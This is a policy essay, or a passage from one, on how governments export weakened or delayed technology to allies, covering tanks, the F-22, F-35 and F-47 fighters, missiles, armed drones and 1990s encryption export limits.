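The Soviet Union had much less trouble selling weaker weapons to its allies. Its army adopted the T-72 tank in the early 1970s, and Poland and Czechoslovakia later built the export version, the T-72M, under licence. The early T-72M had a solid cast steel turret, while the Soviet army's improved T-72A had a turret with a filling that gave better protection. A later version, the T-72M1, reduced the difference in armour. Export customers also tended to get poorer ammunition. Moscow withheld other tanks completely. The East German army never received the T-64, although many Soviet units in East Germany were equipped with it.

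These governments belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, and expected to fight under Soviet command with common equipment. Western export controls barred them from buying modern tanks elsewhere, and their factories depended on Soviet licences. Romania, the most independent member, developed its own tanks from the older T-55, but few armies would have preferred them to a T-72M. Jordan could refuse an F-5G because it might still get an F-16 or a French Mirage, whereas Poland's realistic alternative to the T-72M was to keep its old tanks for longer.

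The practice also weakened the Soviet Union's position, since in a war with NATO its divisions would have relied on allied divisions fighting beside them with weaker tanks. Soviet leaders presumably accepted this because they wanted allied armies strong enough to help but did not fully trust their governments. They may also have worried that Western intelligence could more easily get hold of a tank in Poland than in a Soviet depot.

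### The F-22 and the Obey amendment

Congress banned exports of the F-22 more than seven years before the first squadron was ready. Representative David Obey added a sentence to the defence spending act for fiscal 1998 that forbade officials to use the act's funds to approve or license a sale to any foreign government. The ban expired with each year's act, so Congress renewed it every year. The House's spending bill for fiscal 2007 would have repealed it, but opponents of repeal kept it in the final act, according to *Potential F-22 Raptor Export to Japan* (Bolkcom and Chanlett-Avery, 2009), another Congressional Research Service report.

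Obey said he was protecting the F-22's stealth, engine and electronics. His critics thought he wanted to hasten the end of an expensive programme, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Raptor Roulette* (2008). The ban also stopped the Air Force from studying which parts an export version would have to omit or what the changes would cost. As a result, members of Congress had no proper estimate of what they would be allowing when they debated whether to lift the ban.

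Japan tried hardest to get the F-22. It wanted 40 to 50 new fighters to replace its ageing F-4s, and its officers saw the F-22 as the best answer to China's growing air force. Lieutenant General Hidetoshi Hirata, who commanded Japanese air units in the southwest, pointed out that he had only one fighter base, on Okinawa, for a huge area of small islands. The F-22 could cover those distances quickly because it could cruise faster than sound. Israel also expressed interest, and Australia's defence minister said in 2008 that he would lobby American politicians for access. Robert Gates, the US secretary of defense, said his department had no objection in principle to selling the aircraft to Australia but could not sell it to anyone until the law changed.

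According to Gertler, supporters of selling the F-22 to Japan argued that it would deter China and let the American and Japanese air forces work together with the same equipment. They also argued that a refusal might look like a loss of trust, because the United States had sold Japan its previous top fighter, the F-15. Export orders, they said, would preserve American jobs and spread the factory's fixed costs over more aircraft. Bolkcom and Chanlett-Avery point out that spreading these costs would save American taxpayers money only if the Air Force bought more F-22s after the Japanese order, and the government was planning to stop buying them.

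The main argument against selling Japan the F-22 was that secrets might leak. Japan had no record of passing on American technology, but Japanese personnel had leaked secret data on the Aegis naval weapon system in 2002. Some Americans also saw Japan as a commercial rival that might use what it learned in civilian products. South Korea had already shown unease and at one point suggested it might seek F-22s too. A sale to Japan would also have made it harder to refuse Israel. Israel's record on transferring technology was worse than Japan's, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and a sale to Israel might have required matching sales to Arab states.

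Iran's F-14s were the standard warning about exporting advanced fighters, because the 1979 revolution turned Iran from an American partner into an enemy. Matthew Molloy, a US Air Force colonel, argued in 2000 that the United States had kept a "maintenance hedge", because the F-14 needed American support and became a white elephant when that support ended. He exaggerated. The loss of support reduced the fleet and grounded many aircraft, but Iranian crews still flew F-14s in combat throughout the war with Iraq in the 1980s, using stockpiled, smuggled and home-made parts.

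Hirata and Edward Rice, the American general who commanded US forces in Japan, disagreed about whether Japan needed to own the F-22. Rice said that the United States had paid for the aircraft and could provide its capability to the alliance by stationing F-22s on Okinawa. Japanese officers replied that they needed immediate control in a crisis, and that without their own F-22s they would have to wait for American approval. A similar disagreement arises over AI when one country can use a model only on another country's servers.

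### What an export F-22 would have cost

The Air Force had not designed the F-22 for export, so a version for foreign buyers would have needed a late redesign. In 2008 Air & Space Forces Magazine suggested that the studies and changes could cost a billion dollars. In June 2009 Senator Daniel Inouye, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, drew on information from the Air Force to tell Japan's ambassador that development and other one-off costs would come to $2.3 billion, and that building 40 aircraft would cost another $9.3 billion. The total came to $290 million per aircraft, roughly twice what the US Air Force had been paying.

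The one-off costs alone would have added nearly $58 million to the price of each aircraft. Japan reportedly offered $300 million towards development, about an eighth of the total. *Congress Should Support the Development of an Allied Variant of the F-22A* (Eaglen and Sayers, 2009) proposed sharing the cost among Japan, Australia and possibly South Korea and Israel. The Heritage Foundation, the conservative think tank that published the paper, also wanted more F-22s for the US Air Force, and foreign orders would have kept the factory open to build them.

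Under Inouye's timetable, Japan would have received its first usable F-22 in 2017, even if it had signed in early 2010. The export lag would have been at least eleven years, about seven of them after Washington agreed to sell. Opponents noted that removing the most sensitive technology would also have made the aircraft more like the F-35, which was cheaper.

General Norton Schwartz, the head of the Air Force, named three obstacles to selling Japan the F-22 (*On F-22s for Japan*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The ban would take time to reverse, the redesign would be expensive, and by then the production line might have closed. Gates had already proposed to end production at 187 aircraft, and President Obama threatened to veto any bill that paid for more. In October 2009 Congress accepted the limit and asked for reports on possible foreign sales. In December it renewed the ban but allowed the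 Pentagon to study and design an export version. The permission came too late to be of much use, because suppliers were already winding down and skilled workers would soon leave. Lockheed Martin delivered the last F-22 in May 2012.

Fear of leaks probably explains why the ban began better than why it lasted. By 2009 a Japanese order would have kept open a factory that Gates wanted to close and taken a customer away from the F-35, which he reportedly recommended to Japan's defence minister that May. Congress kept renewing a one-year ban until there were no more aircraft to sell, without deciding that Japan could never be trusted with an F-22.

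Japan chose the F-35 in December 2011. In 2022 it joined Britain and Italy to develop its next fighter, in a project that American companies will not lead. The F-22 refusal was probably one of several reasons for this decision. Japan also wanted to keep its aircraft industry in work and to be able to modify its fighters without asking Washington.

### The F-35: early access with continuing control

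Foreign governments joined the F-35 programme before the aircraft existed. Britain contributed about $2 billion to its development, Italy about $1 billion and the Netherlands about $800 million. Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway and Denmark each paid between roughly $100 million and $200 million. The United States paid most of the cost, but the partners got some say in the design, an early place in the delivery queue and the chance for their companies to compete for work. Lockheed Martin expected to export the aircraft, so it avoided the kind of late redesign that made an export F-22 so expensive.

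Japan had stayed out of the F-35 partnership because of its own restrictions on arms exports. In 2009 the United States reportedly asked it for about ¥1 billion, or $11 million, for information on the aircraft's capabilities. American officials also said they would not disclose details of its stealth until Japan had decided to buy. Partners had paid far more, but early enough to influence the result. Paying early had already worked well for the United Arab Emirates, which bought a specially developed version of the F-16 that Air & Space Forces Magazine described as far more advanced than any the US Air Force then flew.

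Partners fly much the same F-35 as the American forces but depend heavily on the United States to keep it useful. The aircraft identifies threats by comparing what its sensors detect with files of known radars and other signals. American-run laboratories, which include some partner staff, prepare most of these files, which need regular updates as opponents change their equipment. Partners also draw spare parts from a shared international pool that the American-led programme manages.

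In 2006 Britain's defence procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told American senators that Britain might not buy the F-35 unless it got the technology to operate and upgrade the aircraft independently. The two governments agreed on assurances later that year, but in 2009 the programme office said that no partner country would receive the full source code, the human-readable instructions behind the aircraft's software. Israel won more freedom to install some of its own electronic systems and do more of its own maintenance, which suggests that a determined customer with political support in Washington can negotiate the terms.

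In March 2025, as European governments began to doubt American commitments, several politicians asked whether the F-35 had a "kill switch". The programme office said it did not, but an American government could still do serious damage to a foreign air force by withholding updates and spare parts. The air force could probably fly for a while, but fewer of its aircraft would be ready each month and they would be less able to recognise new threats.

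The United States went further with Turkey, which had joined the F-35 programme in 2002, planned to buy 100 aircraft and had companies making more than 900 different parts. Turkey also ordered the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that the system's radars, operating near F-35s, would help Russia learn how to detect the aircraft. Lockheed Martin handed over Turkey's first F-35 at a ceremony in Texas in June 2018, but the aircraft stayed in the United States for pilot training. When the first S-400 parts reached Turkey in July 2019, the United States removed Turkey from the programme within a week.

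Turkey's F-35s never left the United States. Measured by first delivery, Turkey received the aircraft well ahead of most allies, but a year later it had none. Turkey said it had spent about $1.4 billion, and it also lost its production work. The Pentagon expected to spend more than $500 million on finding new suppliers. In the defence act for fiscal 2020, Congress barred any transfer of F-35s to Turkey until it gave up the S-400.

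Such conditions can also deter buyers. The United Arab Emirates signed an agreement in January 2021 to buy 50 F-35s, but suspended the talks that December, citing cost, technical requirements and restrictions on how it could use the aircraft. Earlier that month it had ordered 80 French Rafales, which are less stealthy but were available on terms it would accept.

### The F-47 and the ten percent

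On 21 March 2025 President Trump announced that Boeing would build the F-47, the successor to the F-22. He said that allies were already calling to ask about it and that the United States might sell some of them a "toned-down" version. He suggested toning it down by about 10 percent, because "someday, maybe they're not our allies".

Nobody can measure a fighter's capability precisely enough to remove a tenth of it, so the figure is a poor guide to what allies might lose. A slightly shorter range would matter little to some buyers, while a small change to the stealth coating or the software could matter a great deal in combat. Trump's reason is more informative, and it is almost the same as Rich's explanation of the FX. But Rich was writing in a memoir after leaving his company, while Trump was a serving president speaking in public about current allies.

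Trump's remark was also more generous than American policy on the F-22, since he was offering some version of the best American fighter before it had flown. Japanese media reported in May 2025 that he had brought up the F-47 in a call with Japan's prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba. But in September 2025 the Air Force was still aiming for a first flight in 2028, so the United States could not deliver one to an ally for years, and a later president or Congress could withdraw the offer before then.

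## Missiles and armed drones, where rival sellers weakened the rules

No other country would sell Japan anything like an F-22, so Congress could renew its export ban each year without sending Japan to a rival seller. Missiles and drones are cheaper to develop than stealth fighters, and Russia, China and eventually Turkey exported their own. American officials had to judge whether refusing a sale would still keep a weapon out of a region or only send the buyer to another country.

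### Taiwan's missiles in American storage

The AMRAAM is an air-to-air missile with its own radar, so a pilot can fire it at an aircraft too far away to see and then turn back. The US Air Force has had it since 1991. By November 2000, Washington had approved exports to 19 countries besides Taiwan, including Japan and South Korea, according to *Congress Notified of Potential AMRAAM Exports to Taiwan* (Boese, 2000).

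American policy, much like Carter's 1977 directive, was not to be the first to bring such missiles into a region. The Arms Control Association's *Three Asian Countries to Get U.S. Missiles* reports that officials applying this policy put Japan and South Korea in a different region from Taiwan, Singapore and Thailand. Those last three could buy AMRAAMs but could not take delivery until a neighbour had something comparable.

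In April 2000, the Clinton administration agreed to sell Taiwan the missiles but to store them on American territory. According to Kan (2013), in *Taiwan*, a report for Congress, the United States could release them if China acquired a similar Russian missile, such as the R-77, or threatened to attack. Senator Jesse Helms found the arrangement insulting and asked whether Taiwan was supposed to "call FedEx" for its missiles once China had attacked. Missiles in an American depot would indeed be of little use in a surprise attack. The policy also kept Taiwan from getting ahead, because unless China threatened to attack, Taiwan would get the missiles only once China had an equivalent.

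In June 2002 two Chinese fighters reportedly test-fired R-77s. By the end of that year the Bush administration had authorised delivery, and Taiwan had its first AMRAAMs by November 2003, twelve years after the US Air Force got its own. Most of that lag came from the nine years before Washington agreed to sell. The storage condition probably added little, because the manufacturer, Raytheon, did not expect to finish Taiwan's missiles until the autumn of 2003. Taiwan bought only 120 of the 200 missiles on offer.

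Singapore and Thailand got their missiles on weaker grounds. The original condition had required a neighbour to acquire the R-77. Nobody in their region had it, but the administration told Congress that China could move its missiles and that Russia had offered some to Malaysia, and a rival's offer was now enough.

The United States kept some control over missiles after delivering them. It long prevented Taiwan from firing AMRAAMs at home, apparently out of concern about China's reaction, and Taiwan's first test shot took place in Florida, according to TWZ's *Taiwanese F-16s Have Fired AIM-120 AMRAAM Missiles Locally For The First Time*.

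### The Tomahawk

The Tomahawk is a cruise missile that ships and submarines can fire at land targets up to about 1,600 kilometres away. It entered service with the US Navy in 1983. Britain ordered 65 in 1995, according to Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, and the submarine HMS *Splendid* fired the first one off San Diego in 1998. The UK government says the missile entered British service that year. Britain therefore waited twelve years for a contract and fifteen for the weapon. The Independent reported at the time that Britain was still the only foreign country to have it.

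The official reasons for selling to Britain explain little. When Britain asked for 20 more Tomahawk missiles, the US Department of Defense's *Proposed FMS to United Kingdom* (1999) said the sale would help an important NATO ally and make its equipment more compatible with American forces. Both reasons would have been equally true in 1985. The 1991 Gulf War, in which the US Navy fired almost 300 conventionally armed Tomahawks, more likely explains Britain's interest. The Royal Air Force could also have had a cut-down Tomahawk for its aircraft, but it chose the European Storm Shadow missile.

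No other country bought the Tomahawk for more than twenty years. American reluctance was only part of the reason, since the Netherlands and Spain both considered buying it in the 2000s and decided against it. In September 2021 Australia announced that it would put Tomahawks on its destroyers under the AUKUS partnership. It agreed to buy more than 200 in 2023 and test-fired its first in December 2024. Japan decided in December 2022 to acquire weapons that could hit bases on an enemy's territory, which it had avoided doing for decades. Bloomberg describes the Tomahawk as a centrepiece of this strategy, which Japan aims at China and North Korea. Washington wanted both allies to do more to deter China, and the design it was sharing was by then forty years old, though much improved.

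Japan accepted some older Tomahawk missiles to get them sooner. It had planned to buy 400 of the latest version, the Block V, for delivery from fiscal 2026. In January 2024 it signed instead for 200 Block Vs and 200 of the earlier Block IV, with deliveries starting a year sooner, because of what it called an increasingly severe security environment (USNI News, 2024). The first arrived in March 2026 (Jiji Press, *Japan Announces Start of Tomahawk Missile Deliveries to MSDF*, 2026), and the destroyer *Chokai* fired one on 29 July (Rahmat, *JMSDF conducts first firing of Tomahawk missile*, 2026). The export lag is 43 years counted from 1983, but Japan's own policy ruled out such a weapon for nearly all of that time.

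### The 300-kilometre line

Armed drones are covered by the *Missile Technology Control Regime* (MTCR), which the United States and six other countries set up in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It now has 35 members, which apply common guidelines through their own laws. The guidelines divide exports into two categories, described in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Category I includes any complete missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members should apply "a strong presumption to deny" such exports, whatever their purpose, and approve them only on "rare occasions". Drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres but carry less than 500 kilograms fall into Category II, where governments have more freedom to approve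 exports.

Treating drones as missiles made some sense in 1987, because many of them flew one way, as targets for testing other weapons. The American MQ-9 Reaper takes off, circles for many hours and returns, much like an aircraft, but it can carry enough to fall into Category I. China, which never joined the regime, says the drones it exports fall just below the Category I line. The published payload of its Wing Loong II is 480 kilograms.

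Even close allies waited for armed American drones. Britain had them from 2007. Italy, which already flew unarmed Reapers, asked in 2011 to arm them and got approval in late 2015, according to Bellingcat's *Reaper Drones Revealed to Be Operating from Jordan* (2016). France armed its Reapers in 2019. *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, dates the arming of the Italian, Dutch and Spanish aircraft to the two years before March 2025. Italy therefore armed its drones years after Washington approved its request.

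Partners in the Middle East had more trouble buying American drones. American officials worried that drones might fall into hostile hands, help governments suppress unrest or erode Israel's military advantage, according to *Context*, part of a study by RUSI, a London defence institute. In 2013 the United Arab Emirates ordered the Predator XP, an export version that the manufacturer had modified so that it could not carry weapons. The United States refused to sell the Emirates armed drones, so they bought Wing Loongs from China (RUSI's *United Arab Emirates*). Iraq could not get the Predator or the Reaper while it was fighting the Islamic State. In 2015 it bought at least three Chinese CH-4Bs, and by mid-2018 it claimed more than 260 strikes with them (RUSI's *Iraq*). The United States refused Jordan even the unarmed Predator XP, and Jordan reportedly bought two CH-4Bs around 2016 (RUSI's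 *Jordan*). Saudi Arabia, which also failed to get the American drones it wanted, bought Chinese ones too.

The Chinese drones were poor substitutes in some respects. The United States would not connect them to its command networks because it feared leaks, so Iraq could not use its CH-4Bs where Western special forces might be nearby, as in the battle for Mosul. Iraq also had no satellite link, without which a drone can fly only about 150 to 200 kilometres from its ground station. The Emirates had to fly their Wing Loongs alongside the unarmed Predators, which had far better sensors, according to AIN (2023), an aviation publication. Jordan tried to sell its CH-4Bs in 2019, and by then only one of Iraq's reportedly still worked, according to Middle East Eye's *Will US drone sales to the UAE clip Chinese wings*.

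Iraq still had good reason to buy them. It could order cheap Chinese munitions as needed, whereas the slow American sales process had left it short of Hellfire missiles early in the war.

### How Washington loosened the rules

In April 2018 the Trump administration replaced President Obama's drone export policy with a looser one that let manufacturers sell armed drones directly to foreign governments. It had also proposed to the other MTCR members that slower drones count as Category II, but the regime works by consensus and they did not agree. In July 2020 the administration decided on its own to treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour, including the Reaper, as Category II. According to *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020), the White House said the old standards gave countries outside the regime an unfair advantage and left allies with "subpar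 technology".

President Biden kept the 2020 policy. In September 2025 the second Trump administration announced that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for manned fighters. An American official said the aim was to stop ceding the market to Turkey and China, according to *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025). Reuters (2025) reported that the change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. According to the law firm Steptoe, an August 2026 rule from the Commerce Department eased controls on smaller drones, partly because buyers could already get comparable ones elsewhere, but kept the controls at a range of 300 kilometres and a payload of 500 kilograms.

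Rival sellers clearly drove much of this. Officials cited them each time, though the manufacturers had also lobbied for years and stood to gain from stressing Chinese competition. RUSI's researchers thought the Emirates and Jordan bought Chinese drones partly to persuade Washington to sell them American ones. RUSI's *Pentagon is scrambling as China ‘sells the hell out of’ armed drones* (2019) quotes the analyst Jack Watling, who said the first Trump administration lowered its threshold partly because of the Emirati purchases.

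However, looser rules did not guarantee delivery. In November 2020 the State Department approved the sale of 18 armed Reaper-type drones to the United Arab Emirates for an estimated $2.97 billion, but the United States later suspended the sale. In 2025 the United States was still withholding large drones from Ukraine because Russia might capture the technology.

Critics thought the concessions would do more harm than good. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that relaxing the regime for drones could help justify relaxing it later for ballistic and cruise missiles. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, predicted in 2020 that the change would not win markets that China and Israel already dominated. She was right about sales in the next few years. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, another Washington think tank, counts 69 sales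 of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of them, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent, which is five or six sales.

### Whether refusal slowed the spread

Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020) reported in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* that another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of these bought from China, and only France bought from the United States. The three political scientists concluded that American restrictions had not prevented the spread. By March 2025, Drone Wars UK counted 48 countries with larger, reusable armed drones, and 23 of those countries had got their first from Turkey.

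These counts show that armed drones spread despite American refusals to sell them, but the refusals may still have had some effect. Nobody knows how many countries would have had armed drones by 2019 if the United States had sold them freely. Horowitz and his colleagues expected the drones to spread faster overall once Washington relaxed its rules, which implies that the rules had been holding some buyers back. Lawfare's earlier essay *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones* found no "rampant" spread, because only Israel, China and perhaps Iran had built advanced armed drones of their own. That judgment was reasonable when few countries made them, but it gave too little weight to how many others could buy from a single willing exporter.

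The restrictions were meant to keep armed drones from risky buyers, but they seem to have held back democracies most, including some of the safest buyers. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), a statistical study covering 1994 to 2019, found that a country's type of government made no significant difference until 2010. After that, non-democracies became significantly more likely to seek and obtain armed drones, which the study attributes to China's entry into the market. Nine of China's eleven customers were non-democracies. Italy was unlikely to buy a Chinese Wing Loong drone, so it waited for Washington, while the Emirates did not have to wait.

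### "If we don't sell it, someone else will"

American officials and arms companies often oppose restrictions on sales by arguing that buyers will just go to another supplier. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) argues that changing suppliers is much harder than this suggests. A new weapon needs its own spare parts, training and maintenance, and it may not work with what the buyer already has. The buyer also risks losing support for its existing American equipment. The paper adds that Washington contradicts itself when it defends arms sales as a source of influence, because they would give it very little influence if customers could easily go elsewhere.

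Stimson's two case studies are Pakistan and Turkey. Pakistan bought more from China whenever Washington cut it off, but the Chinese weapons it got during the Cold War were mostly simpler, and it made concessions to keep its American F-16s flying. Turkey turned mainly to other NATO countries. Even after it lost access to the F-35 over its Russian air defence system, it pressed for more F-16s instead of switching to Russian fighters. Stimson calls this a short study and asks for statistical work on many more countries.

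The slogan fits drones better than fighters, because a government can add a few drones to an air force built around American aircraft without replacing anything, and China sold them cheaply. Iraq got Chinese drones within a year or two of being refused American ones. But Stimson is right that the political damage is easy to exaggerate. The Emirates and Jordan remained close American partners and still wanted Reapers, and China received complaints as well as income.

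Turkey's history also shows that refusing to sell weapons can hurt the seller decades later. Congress imposed an arms embargo after Turkey occupied part of Cyprus, and the shortages of 1975 to 1978 led Turkey to invest in its own arms industry. According to Stimson, Turkey has since reduced the foreign share of its equipment from 70 to 30 percent. It later sought armed American drones but failed to get them and developed its own, and by 2021 it was the world's largest supplier of military drones. American refusals were not the only cause, but they helped create a competitor that Washington now cites as a reason to relax its rules.

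### Waiting in the production queue

An ally can also wait years for weapons the United States has agreed to sell. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that studies Taiwan's backlog of American weapons, compared the average time from a sale's public announcement to final delivery, using schedules as of January 2024.

| Weapon | Taiwan | Other buyers |
|---|---|---|
| HIMARS rocket launcher | 4.5 years | Indo-Pacific 4; Europe 3.6; Middle East 3 |
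| F-16, latest version | 7 years | Bahrain and Morocco 8; Bulgaria and Slovakia 6 |
| Abrams tank | 7 years | Saudi Arabia 5; Poland 4 |

Taiwan was then waiting for about $19 billion worth of weapons. The comparison suggests that Taiwan waits longer than most buyers, but it is based on only a handful of sales. Cato left out Poland's HIMARS order, announced in 2017, because it had no clear final delivery date. The first launchers arrived only in 2023, so including that order would have raised the European average considerably. Taiwan's order for 66 F-16s was also by far the largest F-16 order in the comparison, and large orders take longer to finish.

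The table's figures start at the announcement of a sale, so they also leave out any earlier refusal. Taiwan first tried to request new F-16s in 2006, but the Bush administration would not accept its letter of request. The Obama administration offered to upgrade Taiwan's existing F-16s instead. Washington announced a sale of new aircraft only in August 2019, so Taiwan waited 13 years for permission before the seven years in the table began.

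The queue grew longer in 2026, when the United States went to war with Iran. American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks and at least 1,060 Patriot air defence missiles, according to estimates from the think tank CSIS cited in Breaking Defense's *The US is delaying weapon sales to allies*. CSIS thought restoring the pre-war Tomahawk stock could take until 2030 or 2031. In May the acting navy secretary, Hung Cao, told senators that deliveries to Taiwan were on "pause" to keep enough munitions for the war. Norway, Estonia and Lithuania said the United States had warned them of possible delays, and the Financial Times reported similar warnings to Britain and Poland.

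Reports conflict on whether Japan's Tomahawk missiles will be delayed. The Financial Times reported that Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, had told his Japanese counterpart to expect serious delays, which one source said could last up to two years (*U.S. Informs Japan of Tomahawk Missile Delivery Delays*). Jiji Press' *Japan’s Koizumi Denies Delays in Delivery of U.S. Missiles* (2026) quotes the Japanese minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, as saying that "no such talks took place" and reports him saying that the delivery schedule had not changed. A minister has reasons to deny such a problem in public, but the first missiles had arrived on time two months earlier.

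Officials chose who would wait, though nobody designed these delays to keep technology from allies. In 2025 Washington moved Switzerland back in the queue for Patriots so that Ukraine could have them sooner, and the Swiss delay could reach five years. American arms sales were largely first-come, first-served until the executive order of February 2026 gave priority to countries that spend more on their own defence. In May the administration used emergency powers to approve $8.6 billion in sales to Israel, Qatar, Kuwait and the Emirates. Tom Karako of CSIS asked whether Qatar's Patriot missiles would now come off the production line before those ordered earlier.

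Some of those customers have begun to look for other suppliers. Denmark chose the French-Italian SAMP/T air defence system over the Patriot in late 2025. Karako attributed the decision to Denmark's place at the back of a very long line for Patriots, while Elias Yousif of the Stimson Center also pointed to President Trump's threats against Greenland, which is part of the Kingdom of Denmark. Switzerland has considered cancelling its Patriot order and says it may need an additional system, preferably one made in Europe.

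## Encryption and GPS in weaker versions for the rest of the world

Fighters and missiles have only a few dozen possible buyers, nearly all governments, but in the 1990s the United States also gave foreigners weaker versions of two technologies that millions of ordinary people used. One was encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The other was the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites let a receiver calculate its position. The United States largely gave up both policies in 2000.

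### Why encryption was a munition

For most of history, governments and armies were the main users of codes, and intelligence agencies learned a great deal by breaking them. American arms regulations therefore put encryption on the Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles. Until 1983, every export needed its own licence from the State Department.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by a committee that had questioned senior officials, identified two purposes of the export controls on encryption. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption, which intelligence officials accepted they could not stop for good. The second was to let the government see what companies were developing, since a company had to show its product to officials before exporting it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign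 communications, took part in these reviews.

Being an ally made little difference, except for Canada, since exports there generally needed no licence. Elsewhere, access depended on the type of customer. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for money transactions, and foreign offices of American companies could usually get a licence for strong products. Other customers, such as a German manufacturer, generally had to use the mass-market export version.

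### The 40-bit limit

An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1992 the NSA agreed with a software trade association that companies could easily export mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. The programs also had to use one of two approved encryption methods and prevent users from substituting a stronger one. Critics warned at the time that such short keys would spread "a false sense of security", Garfinkel reported in *NSA allows encryption*. The National Research Council's committee could find no analysis behind the number 40 and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

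A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tries a million keys a second can test them all in just under 13 days, and on average it will find the right one in half that time.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all at a million a second | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 13 days | Mass-market exports from 1992 |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2,300 years | Exports freed around the end of 1998 |
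| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585,000 years | Lotus Notes, North American edition |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^25 years | Netscape browser, American version |

Faster computers would not have helped much against the 128-bit keys in the American version of Netscape's web browser. A machine a million times faster could search all the 40-bit keys of the export version in about a second, but it would still need nearly a billion times the age of the universe to search all the 128-bit keys.

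The export browser was easy to make, unlike an export version of the F-22. It generated a 128-bit key, as the domestic version did, but sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, so an eavesdropper had to guess only 40.

In July 1995 a member of an internet mailing list posted an encrypted recording of a purchase he had made under an invented name through the export version of Netscape. Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computer science institute INRIA, found the key to the recording in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Another group had found it two hours earlier. Volunteers around the world then broke a second example in under 32 hours. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology repeated Doligez's result in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer.

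Doligez concluded that the export version was too weak to resist amateurs. *Re: SSL challenge -- broken !* (1995) quotes John Pettitt's reply on the mailing list that there were hundreds of cheaper ways to steal a credit card number. He was right about credit cards in 1995, but a company's plans for a takeover or a new product could easily be worth eight days of computer time, and computers were getting cheaper every year.

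### Lotus Notes and a key for Washington

Foreign customers of Lotus Notes, which companies used to share documents and messages, had lost confidence in its 40-bit export edition. In January 1996 its makers introduced an international edition with 64-bit keys. To get permission to export it, they gave the US government a way to learn 24 bits of each key.

*Re: Lotus Notes* (1996), an explanation from the company, describes how this worked. Whenever the program created a key for a confidential message, it encrypted 24 of the key's 64 bits with a public key supplied by the US government and attached the result to the message. Only the government could decrypt those 24 bits, so it had to guess only the remaining 40, while anyone else had to guess all 64, about 17 million times as much work.

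The international edition thus protected foreign customers against criminals and most other governments much better than before, but hardly any better against the United States. Ray Ozzie, who led the program's development, said "we were desperate enough" to negotiate a short-term solution, according to IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996), but he did not think it was the right long-term answer. The arrangement suited a government that wanted allies' businesses to be safe from everyone but itself. Few foreign customers would have chosen the international edition if they could have bought the North American one.

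### Lost sales, and weaker software at home

American software companies argued that the rules drove their customers to foreign rivals. One trade group cited a survey that found $160 million of known losses in 1993, while another estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. The National Research Council's committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Customers seldom explained why they had chosen another supplier, and some avoided American companies from the start because they expected trouble with licences. When a company lost a sale of office software because of its weak encryption, it was also unclear whether to count the value of the whole program as lost or only the value of the encryption feature.

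Foreign alternatives existed, but many were poor. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, including American ones. One foreign manual the committee read suggested that a user called Bill might choose "billbum" as his key. The Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in, the kind most office workers needed.

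The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide but could not affect major powers, which made their own encryption. It also noted that few Americans used encryption either, so the rules were probably not the only cause. Still, the controls seem to have worked best against ordinary businesses and private users, few of whom were important intelligence targets.

The rules also weakened the software that Americans used, though no law limited encryption inside the United States. Netscape limited the free download of its browser to weak 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it too. Americans could buy a boxed version with strong encryption, but far more of them used the download because it was convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 everywhere with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, though the committee expected that many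 would not bother. For companies that made about half their sales abroad, selling and supporting one weak version was often cheaper than maintaining two. The FBI told the committee that export controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption within the United States. The agency presumably did not mind, since encryption can hinder its wiretaps.

### The court challenges

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he needed one for the source code, a set of instructions in English, and an academic paper about the method. After he sued, it withdrew its objection to the paper.

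In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) held that the constitution protects source code as speech because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. The regulations required a licence before publication and gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse one. They exempted printed code, so Bernstein could have published his in a book without a licence, but he needed one to give a foreigner the same code on a floppy disk.

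The court then agreed to the government's request to rehear the case, which cancelled the decision. In April 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the constitution protects source code, but it sent the case back to a lower court because the government had just changed the rules. Neither appeals court left a final ruling on whether the government could require a licence to publish encryption code.

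### How the limit ended

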